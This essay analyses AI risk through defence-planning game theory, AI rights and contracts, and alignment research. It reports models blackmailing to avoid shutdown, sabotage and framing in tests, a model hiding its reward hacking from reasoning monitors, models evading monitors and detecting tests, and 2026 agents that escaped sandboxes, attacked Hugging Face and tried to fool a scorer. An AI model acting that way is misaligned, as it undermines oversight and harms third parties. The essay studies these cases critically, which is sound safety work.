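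If the attacker has to decide on this information alone, he chooses B, and the defender should put everything into stopping B. But suppose he can find out in advance whether B will work. If it will, which has a 60% chance, he uses B. Otherwise he tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Concentrating on B is now expected to save 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defences is expected to save (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000. The defender's estimates of success are correct in both cases, but in the second she would choose the worse defence if she assumed that the attacker would act on the same information as she did.

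A forecast can also turn out wrong because the attacker reads it. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who sees the defender's ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. He avoids the top two because she will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he carries out the third. The attacks ranked most likely will therefore never happen, whatever the ranking is.

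Their remedy is to consider a range of probabilities that the attacker might be acting on, and to choose the defence with the smallest maximum expected loss across that range. The range needs a limit, because if it includes an opponent that can get through any defence, every defence has the same worst case and the method can't choose between them. This is a serious difficulty with superintelligence, since nobody knows what it could do. People can still use the method for AI systems whose abilities they can measure or restrict.

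### The dispute over event trees

The US government had to choose between the two kinds of planning when it assessed the risk of bioterrorism. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The model used an event tree, a diagram that divides a disaster into steps and gives each branch a probability. Experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose a given target, choose a given pathogen, acquire it, and so on. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* explains that this kind of analysis was first used for engineering failures, random hazards and acts of nature, such as reactor accidents and storm damage.

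A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the model and advised DHS in 2008 not to base decisions on it until DHS had corrected its faults. One of the committee's main objections was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events. The committee said that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input", so analysts should describe what the terrorists want, what they can do and what they can see, and then work out what they would choose. The committee also objected to how the model handled repeated attacks, because the first attack would change all the model's assumptions. By contrast, forecasters learn little from one hurricane about the odds of another the following year.

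*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. An event tree would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant. This is not entirely fair to event trees, because any detailed scenario is improbable, including the ones that happen, and an analyst is supposed to add up the risk over all of them. The committee's objection is more convincing when applied to changes in defence. In the two-site example, an analyst whose event tree kept the probabilities at 8% and 2% would recommend the full wall at A and predict a loss of 2. The opponent would then attack B, and the expected loss would be 10.

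The committee proposed three alternatives. One was to keep the tree but replace the random events that stood for terrorists' decisions with the most damaging choices. Another was a game-theoretic model. The third had three stages. The government buys its defences, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with what it has already bought. For example, it could hand out an anthrax vaccine it had stockpiled, but not one it had decided against. The planner works backwards from the last stage to find the purchases that leave the least damage in the worst case.

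In its reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) said that risk experts disagreed about event trees and that its own experts had already taken terrorists' decision-making into account when estimating the probabilities. That is a reasonable way to get a first estimate, but the estimate will be out of date once the government builds something new and the terrorists notice.

DHS's better argument against the alternatives was that they assumed an unrealistically well-informed attacker, who always knew which early choices would eventually do the most harm. Even the US government, after a decade of work on such models, couldn't always predict the consequences of an attack. DHS thought an accurate model would need to use the consequences that terrorists expected, about which there was very little evidence. The committee accepted that its three-stage model was very conservative but regarded this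 as good management. If terrorists aim at something other than maximum damage, the defender does better than the model predicts.

DHS's argument applies less well to a superintelligence than to a terrorist group. An AI that understood biology or computer networks better than the defenders did would be much closer to the attacker in the committee's model. For less capable systems, worst-case planning could waste a lot of money defending against attacks those systems would never devise.

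### When more defence attracts more effort

Governments have to prepare for storms and attackers from the same budget. After the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, Zhuang and Bier (2007) modelled how to divide it in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*. In their model, the attacker decides whether to attack and how much effort to put in. A stronger defence can make him give up because attacking is no longer worthwhile, or make him try harder to compensate.

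In one of their examples, the probability of damage is *a* / 10(*a* + *d* + *c*), where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is spending on defence and *c* is the target's initial security. Suppose that *c* is 1 and a successful attack is worth 500 to the attacker, measured in units of effort. With no spending on defence, his best effort is about 6.1, and the probability of damage is 8.6%. If the defender spends 11.5, his best response is to roughly double his effort to 12.5, and the probability drops only to 5%. It would have dropped to 3.3% if his effort had stayed the same. If she spends more than 11.5, his effort declines, and at 49 he gives up altogether. If a successful attack is worth only 25 to him, spending on defence never raises his effort, and 1.5 is enough to deter him.

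The defence still helps in this example, but less than a calculation based on storms would suggest, because an opponent can respond to it, whereas a hurricane doesn't get stronger when a town raises its sea wall.

Zhuang and Bier also found that a defender should usually advertise her defences. If each side has to guess what the other will do, she can't completely deter an attacker who is interested in the target, because a defender who expected no attack wouldn't spend money on defence, and an attacker who guessed this would attack. She can avoid this problem by building her defences first and letting him see them. This works reliably with a single target, but if there are several, the attacker may move to another, so she also has to avoid leaving an easy alternative.

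In an example with two targets, the attacker values damage to the second 30 times as much as damage to the first. If the first were the only target, the defender would protect it against terrorism and spend nothing on natural disasters. With both targets present, the attacker concentrates on the second, so the defender does better to protect the first against natural disasters instead. Zhuang and Bier concluded that hardening many targets tends to be a poor defence against terrorism, because the attacker can always redirect his effort. For this reason, they thought DHS might have neglected natural disasters, but their result is not an argument against intelligence work or border security, which protect many targets at once.

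The model was meant to give qualitative insight rather than support particular decisions. It assumes that each side knows the other's aims and options, which is a much stronger assumption for an AI than for most human attackers.

Some spending helps against both kinds of threat. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) includes this "all-hazards" protection as a third option alongside measures against disasters and measures against terrorism. The offline backup in the case of the deleted records is an example, though protecting it from an AI takes more precautions than protecting it from a fire.

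### Paying for peace

An opponent that responds to walls may also respond to offers. Suppose the opponent in the two-site example gains 20 from an attack that does full damage and 10 from an attack on a half-wall. With half-walls at both sites, it expects to gain 0.10 × 10 = 1 a year, while the defender expects to lose 5. If she pays it 2 a year to leave the sites alone and it keeps its word, it is 1 a year better off and she saves 3. Any payment between 1 and 5 would leave both better off.

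She also has to consider the risk that it will take the money and attack anyway. Let *h* be the chance that it honours the deal. Her expected cost is then 2 + 5(1 − *h*), compared with 5 if she pays nothing. The deal is worth making when

2 + 5(1 − *h*) < 5, so 5*h* > 2, and *h* > 40%.

No such deal is possible with a storm. The walls are still useful in negotiating with the opponent, because without them the opponent would expect to gain 2 a year and would want a larger payment. A defender who plans to negotiate should therefore maintain her walls.

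When the opponent gets a chance to attack, it can gain 10 immediately, but the payments then stop and it goes back to expecting 1 a year instead of 2. If it values future years as much as the present one, it will hold back only if it expects the deal to last more than ten more years. A long relationship can therefore make a promise believable when a single payment wouldn't.

Zhuang and Bier suggest, as a subject for future research, a similar contract in which the defender would pay "rent" to an attacker who gave up his attacks. They point out that this would encourage other people to pose as attackers to collect the rent. One solution might be to require the attacker to hand over his weapons first, since impostors wouldn't have any.

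### Contracts with AI systems

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes deals of this kind with AIs, in which they would receive an income and be paid for specific services. A company might tell a model that the attempt to align it may have failed, and offer the model a million dollars for showing that it is misaligned. The company could also pay for evidence against other AIs, or pay a misaligned AI to do work it would otherwise be unwilling to do. MacAskill compares this to rich democracies, where rebellions are rare and most people have a lot to lose and little to gain from them.

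The offer of money for evidence of misalignment has the same problem as Zhuang and Bier's rent. A well-behaved AI that had a use for a million dollars, even for charity, might pretend to be misaligned to get the money. The company would have to ask for something only a misaligned AI could provide, such as the location of a backdoor it had hidden in the company's software.

Another difficulty is how much an AI would have to be paid to keep the peace. MacAskill considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the world economy, which he values at roughly a quadrillion dollars. If the AI values every extra dollar equally, it will accept no less than $500 trillion. The price falls with its chance of success, so at the one-in-a-billion-billion chance he also mentions, it should settle for a tenth of a cent.

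He therefore recommends training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that they prefer a modest sum for certain to a gamble on a huge one, as most people already do. How much this would help depends on how risk-averse the AI is. If it valued money in proportion to the square root of the amount, an AI with a 50% chance of success would still want $250 trillion to give up the gamble. If it placed almost no value on money beyond the first few billion dollars, a few billion might be enough. The plan therefore depends on training to instil at least one preference reliably. That may be easier than instilling a full set of human values, but it is still a form of alignment.

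The AI also needs some reason to believe that people will pay. In the two-site example, an opponent would give up an expected gain of 1 now for a promise of 2 later only if it thought the chance of payment was above 50%. MacAskill notes that people can rely on courts and centuries of precedent when they sign a contract, while an AI can't sue anyone. An AI may not know whether the offer is real, because developers control everything it sees and might be testing it. Each time a developer uses a false offer to catch a model misbehaving, later models have more reason to doubt a genuine one. MacAskill thinks that people can overcome much of this difficulty.

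Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal solution to the problem. They expect that human-level AIs will by default pursue goals that people don't share, which would put the two sides in strategic competition. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. For illustration, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or hostile (1 instead of 0), so both attack and each gets 1.

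A promise not to attack doesn't change these numbers. According to *Beyond Control*, a summary of the article's argument, peace based on promises alone holds only under very narrow assumptions, and a slight change in the balance of power could end it. Salib and Goldstein also expect little from a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection the law gives some animals. They would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for certain injuries. They note in a commentary for LawAI that the law already gives such rights to corporations and nation-states.

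These rights would allow people and AIs to make many small trades over a long period. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that the gains from this trade would far exceed the gains from war, which would encourage peace, as economic ties tend to do between countries. Small trades also limit how much either side can lose if the other cheats, and the cheated side can stop trading. The proposal doesn't require anyone to think that AIs are conscious or deserve rights, because its purpose is to protect people.

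### A partner that no longer needs the deal

These incentives work only while each side has something to lose. In an ordinary repeated game, a player who cheats suffers for it in later rounds, but a successful war can leave nobody to retaliate. Suppose that trade with people is worth 3 a year to an AI, and that taking their land and power stations would be worth 4 a year. The AI will keep the peace only if its losses from the war would exceed the value of an extra 1 a year for as long as the AI expects to survive. As the AI grows stronger, it stands to lose less in a war. Trade may also become less valuable if the AI can do for itself what it used to pay people to do.

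The comparison with corporations is less reassuring in this light. A corporation keeps its contracts partly because courts can seize its assets if it doesn't, and no court could do that to a superintelligence that had outgrown human control.

Bargaining with a powerful opponent can still make sense for the weaker side. If the opponent in the two-site example could ignore every wall and attacked with probability 90%, it would expect to gain 18 a year and the defender would expect to lose 90. Paying it 20 not to attack would be worthwhile if the chance that it kept its word were above 20/90, or about 22%. People hand their wallets to armed robbers for much the same reason. But the robber may come back, and he may use the money to buy a better gun. The opponent would also be less likely to keep its word if it lost nothing by breaking it.

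MacAskill therefore limits his proposal to fairly early AIs that might fail if they tried to take over, and excludes a "godlike superintelligence" that would be certain to succeed. Salib and Goldstein's case for trade is also most convincing while people can still offer AIs something the AIs need. After that, a bargain would depend on other AIs strong enough to enforce it, or on an AI that cared about keeping its promises.

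Early deals could avoid part of this problem if the AI had to do its share first. For example, a model might disclose a hidden copy of itself in return for payment over the next ten years. It would then have given up the copy before becoming powerful enough to use it. People would need a way to check that there were no other hidden copies, and the model would have to trust them to pay.

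## Experiments on whether models pursue goals and whether training can change them

A deal or a threat can influence an AI only if the AI's behaviour depends on what will happen as a result. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this condition the formal test of an agent, which must be ready to change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if those actions would have different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would do nothing different in a wider pipe, so it is not an agent.

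### Changing what an action does

The simplest example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 70%. If it goes left, the chance is 30%. If the experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three-quarters of the time, the two percentages swap. A mouse that has had time to get used to the new ice will set off left in order to slip right, while a clockwork mouse would still set off right.

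In such a test, an experimenter changes how actions lead to results, lets the system learn about the change, and checks whether its rule for choosing actions changes too. The learning step is essential because a mouse that meets the new ice once, without warning, has had no chance to adapt. Kenton and colleagues draw the results as a graph with one set of points for events, such as the mouse's choice and its final position, and another for the rules behind those events. If moving the cheese changes how the mouse chooses, the graph has an arrow from the rule for placing the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. Their algorithms build this graph from experimental data and, under certain assumptions, identify which events are decisions and what objectives they serve.

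A hurricane fails the test because it responds to conditions such as warm water, which strengthens it, and land, which weakens it, but not to the damage its winds will do. If a town replaces its wooden houses with concrete ones, so that the next storm would do a tenth of the damage, the storm will not turn toward a town that still has wooden houses.

A thermostat is harder to classify. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat on its own isn't an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy is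 fixed once training ends and usually can't adapt.

Language models complicate this, because a model with fixed weights can still learn about a change by reading about it. The agent that deleted its company's backups to make space would be easy to test. Before it starts, the experimenter could tell it that deleting the backup directory frees no space. If the agent deletes files to free space, it should then leave the directory alone, but if it has merely learned from its training data that deletions tend to follow full disks, it might delete the directory anyway. The experimenter would need many runs with different wordings, in case the model was reacting to a phrase that sounded like a warning. Even if the agent clearly passed the test, this would show only that the effects of its actions guided it during that job, and it might have no aims afterward.

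In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) offer an alternative that only requires observing the system. They turn two of Dennett's stances into competing descriptions. The device description lists which output follows each input, and the agent description names something the system optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. They demonstrate this on an object moving around a small grid. Suppose the object's path had a probability of 50% under the agent description and 10% under the device description. Someone who initially thought the two descriptions equally likely should now put the probability that the object is an agent at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

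Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what the system actually does. It may therefore count the rock as an agent, because the rock blocks the pipe as well as anything could. It also works poorly when the system has only a couple of possible actions, since naming a goal is then no simpler than listing the behaviour. People can often only watch a storm or a foreign government, but AI developers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point with one thing changed.

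### One question, ten answers

A system can choose its actions for their effects but do so erratically. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how erratic models are when they fail. They wanted to know whether highly capable AIs will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no particular goal.

Their method divides a model's error into two parts:

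Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it ranges from 0% to 100%.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, and C is correct. A researcher asks a model the question ten times and writes each reply as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen answer and a 0 for each of the others. The error is the average squared distance between the replies and the correct answer. The bias is the distance between the average of the ten replies and the correct answer. The variance is the average squared distance between the replies and their average.

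| Ten replies (C is correct) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| C four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| C four times, A, B and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The models in the last two rows are right equally often, but their incoherence differs because one tends to repeat the same wrong answer while the other's mistakes are spread across different answers. For their main results, Hägele and colleagues used a measure of distance between probabilities instead of this squared distance, and they report that both gave similar results.

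The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included hard science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in risky situations. For the software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each one passed. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time.

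In every setting, the errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared replies to the same question and split them at the median length. The longer replies were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. However, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A long reply may therefore be a sign of incoherence rather than its cause.

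The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it.

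Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, the hurricane comparison is better than its critics allow, because random failures aren't directed at the weak points in safeguards. A second copy of the model can also catch random failures. If a model errs at random on 10% of tasks, two independent copies will both err on only 1%, but if it always fails on the same 10%, both copies will fail on all of those.

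Averaging several replies helps for the same reason. In the last row of the table, averaging ten replies would cut the variance from 0.72 to about 0.07 and leave the bias unchanged, so incoherence would fall from 60% to 13%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging helps, using 320 replies from o4-mini to each science question. They point out that this is rarely possible when an AI acts in the world. An agent that has deleted the backups, for example, can't restore them and try again.

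The conclusion about misaligned goals is harder to accept than the measurements. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while every kind of error shrinks. Suppose a small model has a total error of 10, of which 4 is variance, and a large model has a total error of 2, of which 1.2 is variance. Incoherence rises from 40% to 60%, but the large model is far less erratic.

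Bias is also a poor stand-in for a goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has an incoherence of 0%, but it isn't pursuing anything. A burglar who tries a different window every night has a single aim, but would look incoherent to someone who recorded only the windows. This problem matters most for the open-ended safety questions, where the researchers measured how much the text of the replies varied, because replies with very different wording can serve the same goal.

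Bias can come from a model's failure to learn its training objective or from a mistake in the objective itself. The most serious limitation, which Hägele and colleagues raise themselves, is that their tasks had correct answers, so there was hardly any bias from a mistaken objective to find. They worry that where developers do specify the wrong objective, bias from that mistake will dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. Their experiments show that 2025 models made increasingly random mistakes on long tasks with a known right answer, but this finding does not cover a superintelligence with the wrong objective.

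### Are a model's preferences its own?

*The Hot Mess of AI* measures how far a model is from a target the researchers chose. *Utility Engineering* (2025) instead looks for targets the model might have of its own. It gives a model choices between many pairs of outcomes and tests whether the answers fit a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

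Consistent answers across many outcomes are unlikely to arise by chance. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and a model that chose at random within each pair would have only about a one in ten million chance of giving answers that fit a single ranking. A stricter requirement is that the model value a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a model values saving a forest at 10, saving a lake at 6 and saving neither at 0, then a coin toss between saving the forest and saving neither is worth 5 to it, and it should choose to save the lake instead.

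*Utility Engineering* reports that models form increasingly coherent values as they become more capable, and warns that adjusting their outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them. This finding need not contradict *The Hot Mess of AI*, because the two papers measure different things. A model might give consistent answers to short questions about its preferences, then lose track of its task two hundred steps into a software repair.

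The orderly answers may not reveal the model's own values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys that try to measure how closely a model's values match those of different cultures: that the results reflect the model rather than the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They found significant limitations. A survey can give a consistent picture of a model's values that the same questions in a different layout would not reproduce.

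The same worry applies to choices between pairs of outcomes, although cultural surveys and utility functions measure different things. When a question allows only two answers, a model with no preference cannot show that it has none. If it tends to pick the first option, or the one that sounds more generous, its answers can look like a preference.

Context can change a model's judgement in a predictable direction. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether an AI's replies broke certain rules. One reply encouraged a user to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep without suggesting they see a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule about regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the rule within OpenAI's full set of rules for its models. Across the models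 tested, the larger set almost always made the judge more lenient, and inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Asking the same question ten times might not reveal this, since a model could give one answer every time it saw the single rule and the opposite answer every time it saw the full set.

Anyone who hopes to bargain with an AI needs to know whether its preferences survive such changes. An AI that would accept a payment offered on its own, but not the same payment offered in clause 40 of a contract, would be an unreliable partner even if it meant no harm. Liao and colleagues found that further training and clearer rules made the judge more consistent, but instructions to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

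### Training a model not to blackmail

Training can change how a model behaves, which is a large difference from the weather. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this behavior out, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

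The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses in which the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this training data lowered it to about 1%.

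Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. These conversations looked very different from the tests, because the model had no dilemma of its own to resolve and no tools to use. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

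They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. Few of the stories related to blackmail, and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation. With a large, well-constructed set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that a model can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts. But the tests may partly measure a model's tendency to continue a story. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't change what sabotage would achieve, so a system that chose its actions purely for their effects would have ignored it. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a drama and behaved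 as AIs do in science fiction. Neither the force framing nor the mind framing fits this well, because a natural force doesn't play a role and a determined opponent would pursue the same plan under any name.

Other experiments suggest that training can reduce failures that researchers know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to invent and test training methods against ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used to develop them and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers produced in up to eight hours each.

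How far such improvements spread is uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the test raised test scores but did not improve results in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

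The two accounts from Anthropic are compatible because only some training data carries over to new situations, and developers mostly find out which by trying it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, which could help developers predict this. Until such methods mature, a developer who wants a model to behave well in a new setting has good reason to test it there.

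### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also make a fault harder to see without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a good score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left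 unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

This was a small run unrelated to any model Google released, and even at the end the model mentioned most of its shortcuts. It need not have intended to deceive anyone, because reinforcement learning favours whatever escapes the penalty, whether or not the model has a plan. Still, weather forecasters don't have this problem, because low air pressure shows on a barometer however much people dislike the reading.

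Google therefore avoids using its monitors of reasoning as a training signal, according to a policy passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. This protects the monitors from direct pressure, but a model may learn for other reasons not to reveal its reasoning. According to thezvi's summary of Google's results, Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive, although doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

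### How human does a safe AI need to be?

Imperfect training will leave a model with some motives that its developers didn't intend. According to one well-known argument, this is enough for disaster. Its proponents say current methods will give AIs a mix of alien drives that happened to earn rewards in training. They argue that a superintelligent AI with such drives would get the world it liked best, and that this world would be worthless to people.

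The claim about alien drives is plausible but not certain. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so human ideas of good and bad are available to shape what they want. Evolution, the usual comparison, couldn't give early animals a desire to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. On the other hand, one OpenAI model that was considering whether to cheat filled its reasoning with strange, repeated phrases about "illusions" and "watchers", which hardly suggests a familiar kind of mind. Anyone who treats such episodes as evidence of alienness should also count the many times models simply do what someone asked.

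Even if the drives are alien, the argument still assumes that the AI has unlimited power, and few people would trust a human with that either. Demanding perfect values makes sense for an AI that will rule the world, because a powerful optimiser can turn a small error into a catastrophe, as in the model of meals and customer satisfaction. But developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely and lets people correct it or shut it down, a property that researchers call corrigibility. There is no equally developed argument that a small flaw in an AI's motives would destroy its corrigibility.

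Strangeness alone doesn't show that an AI is dangerous. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that an image classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The classifier is alien in that sense, but it still works well on ordinary pictures. For an AI's alien motives to cause a catastrophe, the AI must behave strangely in the situations that matter, and the strange behaviour must involve seizing power or something comparably harmful.

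A closer resemblance to people might even be a disadvantage. Most people resist being killed or brainwashed, and an AI that did the same would not be corrigible. A conscientious objector, who refuses to take part in something wrong but doesn't sabotage the authorities' response, may be a better example for AI to follow. After the training on ethical advice, a Claude model in the blackmail scenario considered using an engineer's affair to stop its shutdown, rejected the idea, and decided to comply. Anthropic had used human psychology as a guide when writing some of its training stories, but the behaviour it wanted here was not typically human.

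This reasoning is a good answer to the claim that anything short of perfect values means doom. It replaces a very difficult requirement with one that developers can work towards and partly test. But it doesn't show that corrigibility will be easy to preserve in more capable systems. An AI that works persistently and creatively towards a distant result, whatever that result is, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't finish the work. Developers have to remove that reason or make sure other motives outweigh it, even in situations they couldn't include in training.

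### Testing a weaker system to learn about a stronger one

Laboratory tests are the best available evidence about current models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes them as proxies because nobody can test a model in every possible environment. A model may also detect that it is being tested. thezvi quotes Argon's reasoning about whether to hijack a compiler, a program that translates code. The reasoning included the concern that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A researcher who saw only Argon's good behaviour could easily attribute better motives to it.

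Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about the test obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where they gave inaccurate estimates of how often each one would misbehave.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, a researcher can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a model that carried out a million tasks a day could fail at a thousand of them. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of those tasks. They may not be, because an AI, unlike a storm, may behave differently when it gets an opportunity that no test offered it.

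For a superintelligence, the most important of these would be a real opportunity to overpower everyone who might stop it. A laboratory can't safely offer one, and a fake would have to deceive a system that was better than its testers at spotting fakes. Researchers could instead extrapolate from weaker models, but those may not have the abilities that make the opportunity tempting. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that current models are not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic, and that they don't yet know whether their methods will continue to work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

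An AI that would seize power only when it was sure to succeed could pass the same tests as one that never would. The difference might be visible in the model's internal activity. Lindsey's team is developing monitors that inspect this activity, and Anthropic already runs some of them in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

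## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

A laboratory can't safely give a model a real chance to break out, but in 2026 several cybersecurity tests did so by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could attack computer systems. They ran the tests without the safeguards that stop customers from using the models this way, and relied on isolating the tests from the internet. The isolation failed, and the models attacked organisations that had no part in the tests.

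### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which asks an AI agent to break into a program through a particular flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret piece of data, the flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct route to the internet. But the agents could install software through a shared server, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they then found login credentials already exposed online and used them to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

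*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

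Many of these agents had tasks they probably could not complete. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. OpenAI apparently hadn't built the check they were trying to fool, so they could have passed by submitting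 the calculated flag.

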